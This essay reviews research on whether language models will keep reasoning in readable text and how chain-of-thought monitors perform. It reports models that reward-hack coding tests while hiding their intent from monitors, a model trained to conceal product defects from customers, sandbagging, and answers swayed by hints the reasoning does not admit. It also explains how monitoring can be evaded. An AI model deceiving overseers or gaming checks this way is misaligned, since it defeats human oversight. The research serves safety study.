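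Text also suits the way RL assigns credit. If an attempt succeeds, training raises the probabilities of the tokens in it. Suppose a model begins a proof with "induction" 20% of the time and "contradiction" 10% of the time, but contradiction works more often. After enough attempts, training will make the model choose contradiction more often. With hidden vectors, the same input always produces the same vector, so there is no alternative to make more likely. Engineers can add random noise to the vectors or send the error signal back through every hidden step, but both make training more complicated.

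Speed is a further difficulty. RL systems often generate attempts with one copy of a model while they update another, and the updated copy then has to work out how likely it would have been to write each token. An ordinary transformer can do this for a whole text at once, as in pretraining, but a model that also carries a vector from step to step cannot. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write the quantity as

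log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, y the text, π the probability the model assigns, and hₜ₋₁ the hidden vector from the previous step. The updated copy knows everything on the right in advance except h, which it has to recompute from the beginning. A 10,000-token attempt takes 10,000 passes in sequence instead of one.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, also describe a way round this. They run the whole text through the model a few times, processing all positions in parallel. In each pass, every position receives the vector that the position before it produced in the previous pass. On four solutions averaging 420 tokens, three passes recovered the model's stored vectors with an error of about 1.2%, and the model's top choice for the next token matched at 99.88% of positions. They have not tried RL with this method, and a model's attempts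 at problems in commercial training are much longer than 420 tokens.

For pretraining, however, they have shown that the method works, at least at small scale. In one schedule they trained on 75% of the data in the usual single pass, on 22% with two passes and on 3% with three. Training therefore takes 0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 times as long as usual, far less than the tenfold slowdown assumed in the earlier example. The argument that developers will keep reasoning in text because recurrent models are too slow to train is now weaker than it was a year ago.

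### Text as a common format

Web pages, program code, error messages and users' instructions reach a model as text. An agent (a model that carries out a long task with tools) writes a summary when its context fills up and continues from that. Agents that divide a job send each other messages. When a company replaces its model, the new one can read the old one's notes, but one model can't interpret another's vectors until someone trains a translator between them.

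Using text is convenient, and it also helps oversight. Redwood Research points out that if agents' summaries, memories and messages are in text, opaque serial depth stays at that of a single forward pass, however long the agents work. If agents exchanged vectors instead, opaque serial depth would include the longest chain of those exchanges.

But the argument applies only to text that passes between systems. A model could reason in vectors for an hour and then write a one-page memo for its teammates. They and the model's tools would need only the memo, and only someone who wants to know how the model arrived at it would need to read the reasoning.

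### What developers use the reasoning for

A company's own engineers have the most reason to want readable chains of thought. When a model fails a task, the score shows only that it failed. The chain of thought may show that it misread the instructions, didn't know a fact, or found the right approach and gave up, and each of these problems needs different training data. It can also expose a broken training task, for instance when a model writes that the test file is open and it can copy the expected values from there. Without the text, engineers might notice only a suspiciously high score.

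Some safety methods also work only on text. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models on written reasoning that applies the company's safety rules to a request. Anthropic screens its models' text for dangerous material as they write. A company that switched from text to vectors would have to rebuild such systems around the model's internal numbers. Customers get some of the same benefits when they can see the reasoning, as nostalgebraist did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

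Readable reasoning saves engineers time, which gives developers a selfish reason to keep it, and that is more dependable than a promise. The strength of this reason is hard to judge because no company has published how much time it saves. A company might also get most of the benefit from text that is only partly informative. Full-bandwidth transformers still write ordinary sentences, so engineers would still have a log to read and might not notice how much was missing from it.

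### How Coconut works, and how well

If text is as convenient as all this suggests, attempts to replace it should have struggled, and the early ones did. Meta's Coconut, the best known, works in four steps:

1. The model reads the question as usual, followed by a marker that opens the hidden reasoning.
2. It takes the top-layer vector at the last position and places it directly in the next input slot, where a token's vector would normally go.
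3. It runs all its layers on that slot, takes the new top-layer vector and feeds it in again, a fixed number of times.
4. A second marker ends the hidden reasoning, and the model writes its answer in words.

Because the model had never received such inputs, Meta's researchers introduced them gradually. They began with fully written solutions, then replaced the first written step with hidden ones, then the first two, and so on. The model learned from its errors on the remaining text. The hidden steps had to run one after another.

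Meta tested Coconut on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Coconut solved 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for the same model writing out its reasoning and 16.5% for one that answered immediately. It used about 8 tokens or hidden steps per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching through a network of relations, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning scored 77.5%. A vector can hold several branches of a search at once, which is hard to do in a sentence. When the researchers dropped the gradual schedule, the GSM8K score fell to 14.4%, lower than with no reasoning at all, so Coconut too had depended on learning from written solutions.

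Later versions narrowed the gap but did not close it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared two of them, CODI and SIM-CoT, with written reasoning on the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Both learn by imitating a teacher that reasons in words. On GSM8K, written reasoning scored 61.9%, CODI 55.5%, SIM-CoT 56.1% and immediate answers 25.5%, so the hidden steps achieved more than four fifths of the improvement that written reasoning did. On a set of common-sense questions, answering immediately scored 68.3%, higher than all three other methods. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing the hidden steps on such questions does no harm, which suggests that the steps contribute little there.

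### Looping the layers

Jonas Geiping and colleagues took a different route in 2025 with Huginn, the recurrent-depth model mentioned earlier. Its first two layers turn the incoming text into vectors, the middle four do the repeated work, and the last two turn the result into a token. For each token, the middle layers start from random numbers. On every loop, they receive their own previous output together with the vectors from the first two layers, so that information from the text isn't lost. With 32 loops, information passes through 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2) before the model outputs each token.

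The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, so a user can choose the number later. They sent the error signal back through only the last eight loops to save memory. Huginn trained on about 800 billion tokens.

The fairest comparison is with an ordinary model that the team trained the same way on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, the ordinary model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems and Huginn, the looped model, solved about 9%. By the end of training, Huginn solved roughly a third with 32 loops and none with a single loop. Huginn also wrote out its working, so the result shows that loops can add to written reasoning but not that they can replace it. Its score was modest for 2025, when ordinary models about twice its size solved two thirds.

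### The results of 2026

Interest in these designs has grown quickly. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) cites nine papers on looped or depth-recurrent models from July to November 2026. One introduces Dory1.0-4B, whose name suggests four billion parameters. *Looped World Models* (2026) describes Ouro, the four-loop model discussed earlier, as matching ordinary models two to three times its size. However, Ouro does about four times as much computation per token as its size implies.

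The full-bandwidth transformer is the most serious challenge to text so far. Like Coconut, it feeds the top-layer vector back in at the bottom, but it also keeps the sampled token. A gate uses the token to set how much of each part of the vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token. Wang and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens and compared them with ordinary transformers after training both to follow instructions.

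| Test | Full-bandwidth, 400bn tokens | Ordinary, 400bn tokens | Ordinary, 1tn tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.8% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 48.4% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 47.6% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (coding) | 41.7% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

The full-bandwidth figures are for the version that took 1.28 times as much compute to train per token and read each prompt twice. It used about half the training compute of the trillion-token model, and did slightly better than that model at mathematics and slightly worse at coding. Before instruction training, it also tended to write shorter solutions, as one would expect if the vector was doing part of the reasoning. This effect shrank after instruction training, probably because the example solutions came from models that reason entirely in text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes chains of thought harder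 to monitor.

IBM's invented tokens shortened the output far more. Qwen3-32B, the largest model Ramji and colleagues tried, scored 94.6% on MATH-500 using them, with 167 tokens per problem, including the answer. With comparable training in written reasoning, the same model scored 95.0% with 1,832 tokens. Each invented string had at most 128 tokens drawn from 64 symbols, so it could carry no more than 128 × 6 = 768 bits, much less than the English it replaced. The saving therefore came from writing less information, not from fitting more into each token, although later tokens could still attend to the hidden vectors behind each symbol.

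There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the IBM team switched off Qwen3's "thinking mode", in which it writes its longest chains of thought, so they compared the new tokens with weaker written reasoning than Qwen3's users can get. Second, the saving shrank on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, a competition with 30 questions, Qwen3-8B had about the same accuracy with the new tokens (24.4%) as with written reasoning (25.6%), and used 3,438 tokens instead of 9,343. Since the invented string could not exceed 128 tokens, more than 3,300 of the 3,438 must have been ordinary text in the answer, where the model seems to have continued working in words.

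None of this work is close to frontier scale. The full-bandwidth run in the table took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, over 3,000 times as many, and leading models had probably passed that level by 2023. A milder kind of recurrence has been used at larger scale. In Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, some layers pass a running memory from token to token, and Redwood Research is somewhat concerned about the model.

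Small experiments can overstate or understate how well a technique will work in larger models. Techniques that help a model of one billion parameters often stop helping at a hundred times the size, but Wang and colleagues expect theirs to help deeper models more, because the top layer of a deep model has more to pass back. Companies also have little reason to publish a success. Results up to 2025 supported the view that text was simply better, but the 2026 results from small models do not.

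### Monitoring a model that does not write

Text might also matter less for safety if overseers could read the vectors. Ferreira and colleagues tested this in August 2026. They added a user's suggested answer to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and asked whether a monitor could tell when the model gave that answer because of the hint and when it would have given it anyway. The suggested answer was always correct. A wrong one would have made the task trivial, since the model rarely reaches a particular wrong answer by itself.

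Some of the models hardly responded to hints, so the researchers first trained all of them to exploit hints to varying degrees. They then compared several monitors. One was a larger language model that read the reasoning. Others were language models trained on labelled examples, which read either the written reasoning or words recovered from the hidden vectors. The researchers recovered these words with the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to a vector to see which tokens it most resembles. The last kind was a probe, a small classifier that used the model's internal numbers as the model produced its answer.

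In mathematics, written reasoning revealed when the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, the answer contradicted the last line of the reasoning 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. For example, the model would calculate 60 and then answer 1020. Monitors that read written reasoning beat monitors that saw only the other models' answers, but words recovered with the logit lens closed the gap. On common-sense questions, written reasoning helped monitors no more than the answer alone, because a model can make up plausible support for almost any option. To check this explanation, the researchers swapped in reasoning from unrelated questions wherever the hint had mattered, and the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

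These scores give the chance that a monitor rates a random case where the model followed the hint as more suspicious than a random case where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes did best in most settings, whether or not the model wrote anything. The table shows how the trained monitors did on sets of questions they hadn't learned from.

| How the model reasons | Maths, reading words | Maths, probe | Common sense, reading words | Common sense, probe |
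|---|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words. Their figures support this for mathematics. On common-sense questions, however, the probes' scores fell by 0.17 and 0.25 for the two latent models when the questions were new rather than familiar, compared with only 0.05 for the model that reasoned in words. SIM-CoT's probe scored close to chance on the new questions.

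The study is weaker evidence about the dangers that worry safety researchers. The models had one billion parameters and solved problems in a few steps, so there was little hidden reasoning to miss. More importantly, the researchers trained each probe on labelled examples of the behaviour it was meant to detect, and they could produce those labels by asking every question again without the hint. Nobody has a comparable set of examples of a model planning sabotage. The untrained reader, which had only a description of what to look for, scored 0.87 on the new mathematics problems. Readable text is most valuable for catching behaviour that nobody has thought to train a detector for, and the study did not test that.

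### Why some chains of thought are garbled

The argument for text also assumes that written reasoning will stay readable. The main reason to doubt this is OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning contained strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Researchers disagree about the cause. If careless training causes the garbling, companies have good reason to fix it, because repeated nonsense uses up tokens. But if it is a natural result of optimisation, companies will have to keep working against it as RL grows.

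Those who blame training practice point out that o3 is unusual. Many later models are more capable, and some probably had more RL, yet the reasoning of Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models is much closer to ordinary English. They add that strange text is often inefficient. On logic puzzles about animals, DeepSeek V3.2 shortens "Dog" to "Dg", although "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. A passage of 92 tokens in this shorthand takes only 89 with the words written in full. The model also sometimes slips into Chinese and makes a mistake typical of people typing phonetically, choosing a character that sounds right but means something else. This mistake fits a model imitating people's hurried notes, since a model inventing an efficient language would have no reason to make it.

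The other side replies that readable reasoning proves little unless we know what the developer did to it. DeepSeek deliberately made R1's reasoning readable after RL without such help had left R1-Zero's hard to read. Anthropic trained directly on the reasoning of its earlier models, and accidentally exposed some later models' reasoning to the reward process during part of their training. The evidence from o3 also goes beyond a few odd quotations, since the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. It appeared more often in science questions than in tests for scheming. Versions of o3 from before its safety training already used some words in new senses, though without the endless repetition. OpenAI's later progress has also been uneven. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.012%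 for a version of GPT-5.2.

The repetition, the ugliest feature of o3's text, grew during safety training, when OpenAI trained o3 on written reasoning about its rules. That favours the first side, because the repetition came from a particular training stage and not from the search for better answers. The new word senses favour the second side, since they appeared while OpenAI was training for capability alone.

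The two sides disagree partly about what would count as evidence. If garbled text shows what RL does by default, and readable text shows only that a developer must have intervened, then no chain of thought could refute the view that RL garbles reasoning by default. Supporters of the opposing view can likewise blame any garbled model on incompetence. Samples from successive stages of one large RL run, in which the developer put no pressure on the reasoning, would test both views, but no frontier company has published such samples.

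Both sides accept that developers can probably restore readability without losing much performance. Competition would give a company a reason to keep an odd vocabulary like o3's only if it made the model better at something, and nobody has shown that o3's did.

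## What it costs to keep reasoning readable

Competition is more likely to push developers away from readable reasoning if the "monitorability tax" is large. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used that phrase in the March 2025 paper behind the company's warning about "bad thoughts" to mean what a developer gives up by not training the chain of thought directly. It has since come to include the cost of tokens, the delay to users and any capability developers forgo by not using latent reasoning. These change for different reasons, so a single figure for the tax would mean little.

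### Leaving the chain of thought out of training

A monitor that can spot a model planning to cheat can also be used in training, to take away reward whenever it flags such a plan. When Baker's team did this, the model learned to hide its intent and mostly went on cheating, as described earlier.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the same effect in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it programming exercises with some of the tests revealed, and rewarded it both for passing those tests and for satisfying a monitor that read its chain of thought. They trained three copies and kept the one that cheated most. On new exercises, it wrote 768 programs, of which 663 passed the revealed tests but failed the full set. The monitor flagged nine of those 663 and three of the other 105. A developer who looked only at the monitor's reports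 would have seen 12 alarms in 768 programs and concluded that cheating was rare.

So a developer that refuses to penalise bad thoughts may be giving up very little, since the penalty can remove the evidence of cheating without stopping it. Other ways of training on the reasoning might be more useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* raises, as a research question, whether they could help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to check. OpenAI already forgoes such training to some extent. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the company aims not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought, which leaves room for weaker pressure.

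### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Nobody can tell what a loss of monitorability is worth without a way to measure it. OpenAI's main attempt is a December 2025 study called *Monitoring Monitorability*, which the company summarised in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It consists of 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the model's behaviour.
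- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations concern something that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The score, called g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. If a monitor catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears nothing, so it scores zero. One that flips a coin scores 0.25.

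When a test adds a hint, the monitor's score has to be adjusted because the model may have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose the model gives that answer in 60 of 100 attempts with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. The hint must then have caused at least 40 of the 60 answers, or two thirds. If the monitor flags half of the 60, OpenAI's method divides one half by two thirds, which gives the monitor a score of 75% for catching answers that the hint caused.

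*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is the best case, in which all 30 flags fell on the 40 answers that the hint caused. In the worst case, 20 of the flags fell on answers that the model would have given anyway, and the monitor caught only 10 of the 40, or 25%. More samples can't show which case is true unless the model never gives the answer without the hint. Researchers led by Melody Guan, who also led OpenAI's study, have independently derived equivalent bounds. Scores from the intervention tests may therefore overstate how much the monitor catches, sometimes by a lot.

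### What OpenAI found

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor. OpenAI describes most frontier reasoning models as fairly monitorable. However, its own models did very badly on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can spot reasoning aimed at pleasing the user.

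OpenAI also followed monitorability through two of its frontier RL runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little, and the company concluded that RL at that scale did not materially harm it. OpenAI itself pointed out that these were only two data points and that much larger runs might behave differently. (Its later work on controllability, mentioned earlier, is less reassuring.)

A test for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, had seemed to contradict this because its score fell late in an RL run. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to chance. They had sampled each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept every question on which the behaviour was more common with it. When an intervention has no effect, about half of the questions still pass that filter by luck, and the monitor's score drops because it misses an influence that doesn't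 exist. The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. With it, too few valid questions remained after roughly step 600 for OpenAI to report a score. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that sandbagging would still have been visible late in the run, because the model had largely stopped doing it on those questions.

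The study's comparison of small and large models is its most direct evidence on cost. OpenAI trained models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave each the same RL on mathematics, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A large model that thinks briefly can do much of its work inside each forward pass. A smaller model that thinks for longer to match it puts more of that work into words, so its reasoning is easier to monitor.

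OpenAI calls the extra computing power this takes a monitorability tax. It also uses the term when comparing two ways to use the same extra computing power. Letting the large model think longer raises capability most, but using the extra computing power on the smaller model gives much higher monitorability with only slightly lower capability, which suggests that the tax is small.

But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. It also tested capability on the same kinds of task that the models had trained on. More importantly, swapping in a smaller model works only where that model can reach the required level of capability. A company that sells the world's most capable model at full effort has no smaller model that can match it, and competitive pressure is greatest at that level.

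### What tokens cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's models generate 10 billion reasoning tokens a day, priced at $20 per million. Those tokens would cost $200,000 a day, so cutting the reasoning by 40% would save $80,000 a day, or about $29 million a year.

The actual saving is smaller, though, because the list price also has to cover research, training and profit. If running the model costs a quarter of the list price, the same cut saves $20,000 a day. A company that charges by the token also loses revenue when its models write less, unless customers use them more. Companies have a stronger reason to cut tokens if they sell flat-rate subscriptions or are short of chips. If reasoning takes up nearly all of the computing, using 40% fewer tokens lets the same hardware answer about 1.67 times as many requests.

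Monitoring adds a smaller expense. If a cheap model read all 10 billion tokens at $1 per million, it would cost $10,000 a day. A company might want to spend more, since OpenAI found that monitors generally do better when they are larger or reason for longer.

Most of the $200,000 isn't a tax, because the model needs to write something to solve hard problems, and some of what it writes is padding. Suppose the company could remove 40% of the tokens without making the model harder to monitor, and 70% if it didn't care about monitoring. The cost of staying monitorable is the difference, which is 30% of the bill, or $60,000 a day at list price. To estimate that difference, a company has to know how short reasoning can become before a monitor starts to miss things.

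### How length penalties work

Developers usually shorten reasoning with a length penalty, which reduces the RL reward for a correct answer if the model reasoned for too long. The simplest kind cuts every attempt off at a fixed number of tokens and gives no reward to those that haven't reached the right answer by then. This gives the model no incentive to shorten attempts that already fit within the limit. A developer can also put a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and subtract reward when the reasoning is longer or shorter than that.

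Other penalties compare attempts at the same question. In the version that Anwar and colleagues used, the penalty applies only when every attempt in a group is correct:

reward = 1 − (length − median length) / (longest length − median length),

with a maximum of 1. If the median attempt takes 600 tokens and the longest takes 1,000, an attempt of 600 tokens or fewer earns 1, an attempt of 800 earns 0.5 and the longest earns nothing. As the model learns to write less, the median falls, so the pressure continues. None of these rewards takes any account of whether a reader can follow what is left.

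Shorter reasoning often made models less accurate. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), accuracy declined steadily as a plain length penalty shortened the reasoning. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes such losses to the training procedure. Liu's team at NVIDIA applied a simple length cut-off to a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. At the start of training, all 16 attempts at nearly half of the questions received no reward, mostly because they ran over the limit, so the model could learn little from those questions. The usual algorithm also blocked updates to rare but useful words, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", that a model uses to change course. The team discarded questions on which every attempt scored the same, allowed the blocked updates and measured rewards against the whole batch. The model then regained its original accuracy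 with over 70% fewer tokens.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a 64.3% reduction in reasoning length and a 5.7% rise in accuracy, using a method that penalises a step more heavily the less it contributes to the right answer. These results weaken the commercial case for leaving reasoning long, because they suggest that shortening it need not make models worse. However, they come mostly from models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

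### What shorter reasoning leaves out

Anwar and colleagues measured how one length penalty affected GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, when they trained it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Another model then rated its chains of thought from 0 to 4 on each of Google DeepMind's two measures, legibility and coverage. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings, so perfectly legible reasoning with a coverage of 3 scores 3.46.

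| | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reasoning on GPQA, in tokens | 681 | 315 | 230 |
| Monitorability, GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Monitorability, AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| Accuracy, GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Accuracy, AIME | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning | 3.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the model's reasoning became two thirds shorter and its monitorability score fell by about 8%. Its accuracy fell more, by 19 percentage points on AIME, so a company would have rejected the model for that reason before monitoring became a concern. A better training recipe, such as NVIDIA's, might avoid the loss of accuracy, and then the lower monitorability score would be the only sign of a problem.

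The last row shows CoT controllability, adjusted for length because a shorter text has fewer chances to break an instruction. Controllability roughly doubled. It is still low, but the legibility and coverage ratings would not show the increase.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, report more encouraging results for three smaller models, with four to eight billion parameters. They trained each model to reason more briefly in three ways, using a fixed cut-off, a target length in the prompt, and a length penalty relative to other attempts. To test monitorability, they gave the models information that might sway their answers and asked a monitor whether the chain of thought revealed the influence. When the influence was the user's own opinion, the monitorability score (g-mean²) never fell by more than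 0.08, even where the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Short reasoning can still reveal this kind of influence because a model needs only one sentence to write that the user is left-leaning and would prefer a certain answer.

Medical questions were harder. The researchers added a remark naming a wrong answer, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer." Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models, but with a target of 512 tokens they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the monitor classified its reasoning as ignoring the remark in 40% of cases, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on clinical grounds.

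The length of the text mattered less than how much training had shortened it. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target produced more text than Qwen3-8B did under a fixed cut-off, but it scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. This makes it hard to set one safe minimum number of tokens for all models, so a developer would have to compare each model with its own earlier version.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by which they mean how well the reasoning helped an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the models had become less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After training with a 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes for 91% of diabetic-range samples, about half of those in the prediabetic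 range and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but a reader could no longer reliably predict its answers from that. This is partly a loss of quality that customers would also dislike, so companies have a reason besides oversight to fix it.

Other evidence is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite work by MacDermott and colleagues in which a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, although the models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. They also cite Kaufmann and colleagues, who predicted that length penalties would do harm and confirmed it in toy tasks. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that compression often made models less safe, more prone to fabrication and worse at handling several languages. One method that took alignment into account did much less damage,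 but it shortened the reasoning by only 19.3%. More text does not guarantee better monitoring either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training models with longer contexts may hold back gains in monitorability even when performance rises.

Together, these studies suggest that a developer can often remove around half of a model's reasoning tokens without making it much harder to monitor, and that the danger to monitoring comes from the last large cuts. If that holds for bigger models, the token cost of keeping reasoning readable is well below the total cost of the reasoning tokens. None of these experiments covers agents that work for hours with tools, where companies spend heavily on tokens and overseers have the most to fear.

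### Delay and forgone capability

Delay is partly separate from the cost of tokens. More chips let a company serve more users at once, but they do less to speed up a single user's answer, because a model writes its tokens one at a time. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 seconds, and cutting the tokens by 40% brings that down to 60. A monitor that has to approve an action before the model takes it adds more delay.

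OpenAI left elapsed time out of its comparison of small and large models. The small model produces each token faster but has to write more of them, so it could finish earlier or later than the large one. The difference hardly matters for a coding agent that runs overnight, but it could rule out the smaller model for a voice assistant.

Shorter reasoning can also improve answers. Liu and colleagues had their model with shortened reasoning write several brief attempts in parallel, and report a 27% accuracy gain on AIME 2024 over the original model in the same time. A company that keeps long reasoning for monitoring would give up some of that gain. This is an argument for concise reasoning but not for latent reasoning, since the short attempts can still be written in readable text.

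The most uncertain drawback of readable reasoning is how much capability developers give up by keeping models reasoning in text. The full-bandwidth experiments described earlier showed small gains in small models, and no company has published a figure for a frontier model. The drawbacks that researchers have measured are modest, but the view that competition will end readable reasoning rests mainly on this unmeasured loss of capability.

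### Attempts to lower the tax

A company could pay for extra reasoning tokens only in suspicious cases, rather than for full reasoning on every request. OpenAI experimented with asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and giving the monitor the new chain of thought. This generally made the model easier to monitor, especially when it had originally reasoned very little. The benefit was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer, which suggests that the reasoning reveals more than the answer does. OpenAI calls the results preliminary.

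A more ambitious approach is to train models to describe what influenced their answers. Fu and colleagues built pairs of tasks with and without an intervention and tried three ways of teaching models to describe its role. Two used a copy of the model with extra guidance as a teacher, and the third used RL, with rewards from a model that judged the reasoning and the answer. All three generally raised the scores. But when Qwen3.5-4B was given logic questions with a hint suggesting an answer, one of the teacher methods raised the optimistic version of the score by 12.45 points and lowered the pessimistic one by 6.22, so it is unclear whether the monitor got better at catching answers that the hint caused. The RL method also comes close to what OpenAI warned against in March 2025, because it rewards a model for reasoning that the judge rates highly.

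Anwar and colleagues avoid using a monitor in training at all. They reward a chain of thought for how much it tells a reader about the output that follows, beyond what the question already reveals. In information theory this is the conditional mutual information between the reasoning and the output, I(O; Z | X), where X is the question, Z the reasoning and O the output. To estimate it, they sample n attempts at a question and calculate

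rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

Here π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) is the probability of an output given its own chain of thought, the sum runs over the chains of thought from all n attempts, and |oᵢ| is the output's length. Suppose a model makes four attempts, and one ends in a single-token answer with probability 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains of thought, the reasoning would provide no information about it and the reward would be zero.

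A model could exploit this measure with a private code, for example by mentioning a colour that stands for its answer. To discourage that, the researchers limit how much the model's output after a chain of thought can differ from what the original model would have written after the same text. They also cap the reward for chains of thought that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

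They first tried to repair the shortened GPT-OSS-120B. On GPQA, training from the 200-step version recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5%. If the company in the earlier illustration got the GPQA result, it would give up about $16,000 of its $80,000 in daily savings to recover a little over half of the lost monitorability. The repair did not reduce the model's heightened controllability.

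The second test used the Qwen model that had learned to cheat without triggering its monitor. The model's cheating rate fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of cheating the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest programs. Without the limit on drift, the monitor caught 54.5% but falsely flagged 20.1% of honest programs, and the model solved far fewer exercises properly.

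In the third test, the model had read invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and told it that a monitor was watching its reasoning. After training, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials, up from 39.5%. In both of these tests, the models became more honest as well as easier to read. The added honesty is welcome, but a developer may not always want a method that also changes what a model does.

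Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to undamaged models. On three safety benchmarks, monitors reading a seven-billion-parameter model's reasoning became 3 to 11 percentage points better at predicting whether its answer would be unsafe. On GPQA, however, the stronger setting lengthened GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning from about 71 sentences to 115. The share of chains of thought with a passage that measurably affected the answer rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, a change within the margin of error. Making an undamaged model easier to monitor may therefore increase the cost of generating tokens.

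The recovery figures also need checking. An appendix table puts the repaired model at 3.47 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the 3.48 that the main text gives for the same model before the repair, and the other two benchmarks show the same pattern. The two sets of numbers may come from different scoring runs. The researchers deliberately created the faults they repaired, and they leave open whether the method works on faults that arise on their own in stronger models. They also leave open whether its benefits survive further training. A frontier company would need to know that before relying on the method, because every new round of RL could undo the repair.

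## The case that readability will fade without anyone deciding to drop it

In both views described so far, a developer compares readable text with some alternative and picks one. Other researchers expect readable reasoning to lose much of its value without any such decision. In their scenario, a company trying to improve its products trains a base model that predicts text better, gives it more RL, and trains the next model partly on what the last one wrote. The company keeps an ordinary chain of thought throughout, and the text may still look like English afterwards, but an overseer learns less from it.

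Readability could fade in two ways. Better models can work out more inside a single forward pass, so they depend less on written reasoning. RL can also change what a model writes, or make the model better at controlling what it writes, even if it needs the text as much as before. A developer can try to repair the text with more training, but can't easily remove a model's ability to solve problems internally without making the model worse.

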